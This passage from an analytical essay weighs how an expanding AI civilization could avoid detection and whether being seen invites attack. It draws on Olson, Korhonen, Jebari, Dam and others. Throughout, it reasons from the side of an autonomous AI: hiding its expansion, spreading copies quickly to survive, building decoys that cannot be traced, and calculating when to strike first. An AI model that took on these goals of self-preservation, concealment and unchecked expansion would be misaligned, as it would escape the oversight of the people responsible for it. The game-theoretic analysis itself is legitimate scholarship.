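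*On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) found that the nearest visible expanding civilization would typically be around a billion light-years away and cover about 1% of the sky, give or take a factor of ten. That is the area of about 2,000 full moons. Most of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues searched are too close to test this. Olson suggested a few narrow, very deep surveys, because each would only have to catch a handful of altered galaxies inside such a large patch. A hidden AI could run these surveys without sending any signal.

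These numbers depend on humanity having appeared at a typical time and on every expander travelling at the same speed. Olson conceded that a mixture of rare fast expanders and common slow ones could change the results substantially. He also assumed that expanders are visible, but a quiet one would give no warning even at 0.1c. Kipping treats his own 2026 model as a pared-down version of Olson's general approach.

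### Ships a hair slower than light

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* describes the most extreme case, in which ships accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, about Earth's gravity, until their clocks run 10,000 times slower than clocks at home. At that point they are only five billionths slower than light. A ship crossing the galaxy at that speed would arrive less than four hours after the light that set out with it.

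The ship first has to accelerate for about 10,000 light-years. During that time it falls behind the light from its launch, but never by more than c divided by the acceleration, which is about eleven months. Braking at the same rate adds another eleven. A ship that stops at its destination therefore gives a little under two years of warning from anywhere in the galaxy, and one that crashes into its destination gives about eleven months. The acceleration is this low only because the passengers are human. A machine that could withstand a hundred times as much would cut each delay to three or four days.

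The passengers would also get little warning of new threats. At top speed, 10,000 years pass outside for each year on board, so a planet could go from its first farms to radio in little more than a year of ship time. A species that seemed harmless at the start of a voyage could be dangerous by the end. An AI spread across such ships would have the same problem, though it could leave slower-moving copies behind to keep watch.

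### Whether an observer can stop it

Suppose a hostile observer sees an expansion begin and wants to end it. The first light takes D/c to reach the observer, and a strike at nearly the speed of light takes another D/c to get back. The strike lands no sooner than

2D/c

after the expansion began. By then the front has a radius of 2Dv/c. If v is more than half the speed of light, that is more than D, so the front reaches the observer before the strike reaches the home system.

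If the civilization expands at less than half the speed of light, the strike lands before the expansion reaches the observer, but by then the home system may not be the only target. The table is based on an observer 100 light-years away and an even spread of stars, with ten thousand systems within that distance.

| Speed of the front | Radius of the front when the strike lands | Star systems inside it |
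|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 2 light-years | Home only |
| 0.05c | 10 light-years | 10 |
| 0.1c | 20 light-years | 80 |
| 0.3c | 60 light-years | 2,200 |
| 0.5c | 100 light-years | 10,000 |

If the civilization expands at 0.1c, the observer has to destroy about 80 systems, which contain more than a hundred stars. The observer launches the strike after seeing only the beginning of the expansion, so it must guess which systems the ships will have reached when the strike arrives. A strike at half the speed of light would arrive later, when there would be about 270 systems to destroy.

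With D in light-years, the number of systems inside the front is roughly

0.08 × (vD/c)³.

This stays below one only if the observer is closer than about 2.3 × c/v light-years, where v is the speed of the front. That is 230 light-years for a front at 0.01c, 23 at 0.1c, and less than 5 at 0.5c, barely farther than the nearest star. A hunter therefore has a good chance against a slow expander nearby and almost none against a fast or distant one.

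The count is too generous to the expander, because a system that a probe reached last year is a poor backup if its factory can't yet build anything. The calculation also starts at the first launch, but visible work may begin earlier. If an AI spent 31 years dismantling Mercury in full view before it launched anything, an observer within about 15 light-years could destroy the AI before the first probe left.

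An AI is therefore most exposed early in its expansion, while it is still spreading slowly. If it expands, sending copies to many systems quickly is safer than first growing a bright industry at home. It would get only about a year's notice of a strike launched at 0.99c from 100 light-years away, which is enough time to send a few last probes but not to build many new ones.

### What could still give it away

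An expanding civilization's power source is probably easier to see than its ships. The fission version of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan sends about 230 million probes, two to every galaxy that ships at 0.5c can reach, and uses about half an hour of a Dyson swarm's output. The swarm would be conspicuous, as would the dismantling of Mercury to build it, but an AI would need one only to launch the probes quickly. Launching them over a thousand years would take about 7 × 10^18 watts, a tenth of the power of the faintest cold halo that Garrett expects today's telescopes to detect 33 light-years away.

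Launch lasers are much brighter, but almost invisible to anyone outside the beam. A near-infrared laser with a mirror one kilometre across would have a beam only about 2 million kilometres wide after 100 light-years, less than a hundredth of the width of Earth's orbit. If the laser used as much power as humanity does now, an observer in the beam at that distance would see a point more than 100,000 times as bright as the Sun would look from there. Some of the light misses the probe and carries on towards the destination, so any inhabitants there are the most likely to notice, a problem that launching with a coilgun avoids.

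Engine exhaust would give warning mostly when ships are heavy. A 35-tonne fission probe that braked over a year would release about 80 billion watts, a small fraction of humanity's power use. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the braking to produce a recognizable pattern of radiation, but so briefly that people would be lucky to catch it. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, a ship with the mass of a kilometre-sized asteroid needs on the order of 10^22 watts to keep accelerating for thousands of years, as measured from outside. That is hundreds of millions of times humanity's power use.

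After landing, the probes need power again to copy themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg thought collectors too small to detect from afar, placed on the planets of perhaps a dozen star systems, would supply enough power to reach every star in the galaxy. In their view, taking the universe discreetly would be "only slightly harder than blatantly doing so". But they were thinking of human astronomers, and anyone already living in one of those dozen systems would have a much better view of the collectors.

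## Whether being seen leads to attack

Hiding is worthwhile only if detection makes an attack likely. The earlier example for Ou's inequality assumed that detection raises the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but that number isn't based on any measurement. Game theorists can still ask how a rational civilization would act after finding a neighbour. Their answers range from striking at once to leaving the neighbour alone, mostly because the theorists disagree about who else might be watching.

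### The Hobbesian trap

In the games that Naudé adopted, the attacker loses nothing by striking, and waiting gives the other side a chance to strike first, so attacking is always the best choice. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, found a similar danger in a game where peace is possible. According to the most influential account in the philosophy of language, an utterance gets its meaning from how speakers use it in a particular situation. A linguist can learn an unknown language by living with its speakers and watching what they do as they talk. Civilizations that signal each other between stars share no such situation, so Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argued that an exchange of signals alone could never become real communication. If they are right, neither side can reassure the other by signaling.

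Researchers have applied a two-player game about the Cold War to first contact. The payoffs in this table are invented to show how such a game works. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and the neighbour's second, on a scale from 0 for destruction to 100 for lasting peace.

| | Neighbour holds fire | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| AI holds fire | 100, 100 | 0, 90 |
| AI strikes | 90, 0 | 30, 30 |

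Peace is the best result for both, and it is an equilibrium, since a party that expects the other to hold fire loses 10 by striking. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a party that expects a strike gets 30 by striking too and nothing by holding fire. Let p be the chance that the neighbour strikes. Holding fire is worth 100(1 − p) to the AI on average, and striking is worth 90(1 − p) + 30p, so striking is better when

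p > 1/4.

The AI therefore attacks if it thinks there is a 30% chance that the neighbour will, even though it would prefer peace. The neighbour can make the same calculation, so it may attack even if it isn't hostile. Political theorists call this a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that fear of attack leads people to attack first. Mutual attack is the "risk-dominant" equilibrium here, meaning that attacking is the better choice for a party that thinks the other is equally likely to attack or not.

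Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis concluded that people underestimate the existential risk of contact, and that spreading information about an alien's location would be dangerous. They did not recommend a first strike because they thought that conclusion "might be premature".

Whether suspicion leads to attack depends largely on how much a civilization would lose by destroying its neighbour. If an unprovoked strike left the AI with a payoff of 50 instead of 90, perhaps because it lost a trading partner and gave away its position, it would hold fire unless p was above 5/8. Peace would then be risk-dominant. The argument about translation matters much less, because even a perfect translation would not remove the chain of suspicion.

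### What a strike costs the attacker

An online essay, *Colder Wars*, claims that mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that both sides relied on in the Cold War, won't work in space, and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen 2013) draws the opposite lesson from Cold War history. In 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States deliberately start a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten it. It reasoned that if war had some chance of breaking out every year, it would come eventually, and a later war would be worse. The plan was rejected, partly because some Soviet bombs would have survived any attack, and losing even one city was unacceptable.

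Korhonen thinks an interstellar attacker would have a harder time. A civilization gains no safety by destroying a neighbour that could never hurt it, and if it attacks a neighbour that could, it has to worry about what happens if the strike fails. Korhonen assumes that technology has limits, so no defence or attack works every time.

The attacker also has to aim using old information. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, they would be about 200 light-years apart on average, so a strike would land at least 400 years after the target sent out the light that gave it away. Any survivors could rebuild. Five thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen mistakenly estimates a little over 700), which is a short respite for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. An AI could recover much faster if one copy survived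 with a working factory.

Korhonen puts these worries into a formula. The attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all, destroys the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and has no third civilization able and willing to attack it. Its chance of punishment is

1 − (P_identified × P_hit × P_destroyed × P_no third party).

If the attacker is 95% sure of each, the chance is 18.5%. At 90%, it is 34%. For comparison, some nuclear analysts think the ability to destroy any ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia, and the ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population. Korhonen suggests that an expected loss of 1% to 10% of everything a civilization has could deter it.

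The formula probably overstates the danger to the attacker, because it assumes that every failed attack provokes a counterattack. Survivors would have to identify the attacker and be able to reach it. If only one failed attack in five provoked a counterattack, the risk would fall from 18.5% to 3.7%. The formula also leaves out the danger of not attacking. A civilization that thinks its neighbour has a 30% chance of one day destroying it might well accept an 18.5% risk to get rid of the neighbour now.

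That second gap is worse for an AI that expands than for one that stays small. In a simulation by Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy (2024), a strong civilization may attack first if it expects a rival to overtake it and is unsure of the rival's intentions. An AI that settles ten systems in a century would look like such a rival. The simulation makes attacking easier than it would be in reality, though, because every civilization knows where the others are and strikes land instantly.

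Interstellar ships add to the danger because they can do as much damage as weapons, even when their owner means no harm. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne probe at half the speed of light would hit a planet with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the world's nuclear stockpile. A Hubble-class telescope might spot a larger probe on its way to Earth only 12 to 24 hours before impact. He imagines a human probe accidentally damaging a civilization that had kept quiet out of fear. The civilization mistakes the accident for an attack and strikes back to prevent more. An AI that expands quietly runs this risk every time it sends a probe to a system that looks empty but is inhabited.

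He considers radio messages much safer. An attacker that hears what sounds like a weak, young civilization can't be sure that an older one isn't faking the signals to lure aggressors into the open, which gives some protection to anyone who looks weak. A hidden AI could build such a decoy far from home and watch what happened to it, provided that nobody traced it back to the AI.

### Witnesses

The two-player game leaves out the last factor in Korhonen's formula, the risk that others see an attack and respond to it. A civilization that wipes out a neighbour without provocation shows any witnesses that it is dangerous, and they may decide to destroy it before it reaches them. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are the victim's colonies or relatives, since intelligent species are probably rare. Attacking is risky at any distance, because many civilizations could see the strike if they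 are close together, and the victim has centuries to prepare if they are far apart.

Chao Yu made a similar argument in *The Dark Forest Rule*, a 2015 article in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. An attacker can never be sure that a more advanced civilization won't notice, so attacking even a weak civilization may bring stronger ones looking for the attacker. Yu concluded that a civilization that discovers another should reduce its contact with the outside and neither watch its neighbour nor destroy it. A galaxy of civilizations that followed this rule would look just like Liu's dark forest from the outside, but hardly any of them would attack, so an AI that accidentally revealed itself would probably survive.

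Witnesses restrain an attacker only if they can trace the strike. If they can't, more witnesses may simply mean more possible attackers. Navarro and Pereau analysed this case with a game called the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants a job done but would rather somebody else did it. Here the job is destroying a newly discovered planet, which costs the striker c and is worth v to each civilization that feels threatened. In equilibrium, each strikes just often enough that the chance of nobody else striking is c/v. If c is a tenth of v and a hundred civilizations are watching, each strikes with a probability of only about 2%, but the chance that at least one does is about 90%. Adding more civilizations never brings it below

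1 − c/v.

Ou's formal model gives the opposite result, because a striker's payoff falls with each third party that may see the strike. The two results are consistent if c includes the risk of exposure. When strikes are easy to trace, c can rise above v, and then nobody volunteers. Nobody knows how easy tracing would be. A fast projectile might reveal little about where it came from, but a victim with a record of the sky could at least work out the direction.

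The same reasoning should restrain an AI that is tempted to strike others. The forum post *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* calls a galaxy where this happens a "reverse dark forest". This restraint works only on an AI that expects its watchers to object to its actions and to be able to stop it.

Detection might not lead to an attack. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, starts from much the same drives as Omohundro, but argues that an advanced civilization would want information from inhabited planets while protecting itself against them. That gives it a reason to study a neighbour instead of destroying it, at least while the neighbour is harmless. An AI that had replaced a living planet with identical factories might give such a civilization less to learn and more reason to hold it responsible for the damage.

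### One neighbour suggests many

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, responded to the Hobbesian trap by arguing that finding one neighbour is evidence of many others. Suppose an astronomer thinks it equally likely that almost every region of the galaxy has a second civilization or that only one region in a thousand does. If the astronomer then finds a neighbour, the odds that civilizations are common become about 1,000 to 1. There are probably many others that nobody has seen, and any of them could have attacked either of the two long ago. Since both still exist, something presumably stops civilizations from attacking each other.

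If both sides reason this way, each thinks an attack by the other unlikely, so p in the table above falls below 1/4 and neither attacks. The argument doesn't depend on what holds the others back, but an AI would need to know that before relying on it. Others may be holding back only because they haven't found anyone, in which case an AI would lose its protection once it was found. Survivors would also reach the same conclusion in a galaxy where attacks were common, because the victims would no longer exist to conclude otherwise.

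Even if nearby civilizations do refrain from attacking Earth, they might not spare an AI. Earth's survival suggests at most that they tolerate living planets. It is almost no evidence of how they would treat a machine that was taking over star systems. The quiet rulers Vinding describes, for example, would intervene.

### A limit on confident answers

Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, examined sixteen works on whether to strike another party first and found that ten of them, including Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's game, assume a known set of players. Dam's own model assumes that no agent can be sure it knows of every other agent. Nothing travels faster than light, so replies take time, and no attack is certain to succeed. An agent that has located a neighbour can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. It wants to keep its ability to make decisions for as long as possible.

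In one of his examples, the neighbour is a known aggressor that attacks at every step after the first. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. The agent's strike destroys the aggressor 90% of the time, and each of the aggressor's attacks succeeds 99% of the time. If nobody else acts, the agent's chances of surviving to the start of each step are as follows.

| Course | First step | Second step | Third step | Expected steps |
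|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

Striking looks like an easy choice, since it gains the agent 0.722 steps. But suppose that an unseen party would attack the agent for striking, while if the agent did nothing, unseen parties would destroy the aggressor and protect the agent. The agent then gets barely 1.9 steps by striking and almost 2.8 by doing nothing, so striking loses it up to 0.9. If w is the probability that any unseen party acts, striking is sure to be the better bet only while

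(1 − w) × 0.722 > w × 0.9,

which means that w must be below about 0.445. Beneath that limit, striking is better on average whatever the agent believes about the unseen parties' intentions. Above it, striking may still be better, but that depends on what the agent thinks they would do. Dam proves that the limit is below one half for every course, however much the agent knows about the neighbour. The only exception is an agent that knows every other course would destroy it.

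The limit in this example falls to 0.398 with six steps after the first instead of two, and to 0.039 with two hundred. This happens because the model allows friends powerful enough to make the agent almost certain to survive. Without them, the agent lasts only about ten steps on average even if nobody attacks it, so a longer horizon adds little to what it gains by striking. With their help, it could last nearly two hundred. If Dam rules out helpers, the limit stays at about 0.47 for all three lengths. The figure of 0.039 therefore depends on friends this powerful, and there is no evidence that they exist, although the agent can't rule them out.

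Distance raises the limit by delaying responses. Over six later steps, the limit rises to 0.525 if no unseen party can respond before the third of those steps, and to 0.768 if none can respond before the fifth. Replies between stars would usually be slow, but an agent can never be certain that it hasn't missed someone nearby, and Dam's general result depends on that uncertainty.

Dam also shows that an agent can make itself safer by revealing itself. Suppose a strong attacker with a single shot has already located the agent, and the agent gives itself away to a weak attacker by striking its neighbour. The weak attacker shoots first and usually misses. The strong one, now less confident that its target will still be there, uses its shot elsewhere. In Dam's example, the agent expects to last 4.87 steps out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The example is contrived, but it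 doesn't depend on anyone's strength changing or on a threat of retaliation, and it refutes the claim that being seen always makes things worse.

Dam says his results don't favour any course of action. They show only that advice to strike or refrain can't be based on facts about the neighbour alone unless the agent thinks unseen parties are unlikely to act.

### The AI that has found nobody

Applying Dam's reasoning to an AI choosing between hiding and expanding requires a further inference, because the AI has not located any neighbours. The AI's position is harder in one way, since it has not observed any of the threats it fears, whereas Dam's agent can see its aggressor.

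In the archive example, suppose copies in other systems raise the archive's chance of lasting from 99% to 99.9% if no alien ever acts. In the worst case for expanding, a hunter notices the AI because it expanded and destroys every copy, but would never have noticed an AI that stayed small. Dam's arithmetic then gives a limit of about 0.9%. If the AI puts the chance of aliens acting above that, the usefulness of copies alone can't justify expanding, because hiding is better under some beliefs about those aliens.

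But the same aliens might be settlers, and hiding wouldn't protect the AI from them. So an AI that sees a 5% chance of somebody acting can't justify hiding either until it has a view on which kind is more likely. Raising the 5% to 50% makes the choice more important but doesn't help the AI make it.

An AI could learn something about whether being seen leads to attack by watching other civilizations, without revealing itself. If it found a civilization that had been conspicuous for a million years, it would have good evidence that attackers nearby were rare or weak, unless that civilization was too strong to attack. If it saw several conspicuous civilizations vanish soon after they appeared, it would have a strong reason to stay quiet. Astronomers have not observed either case.
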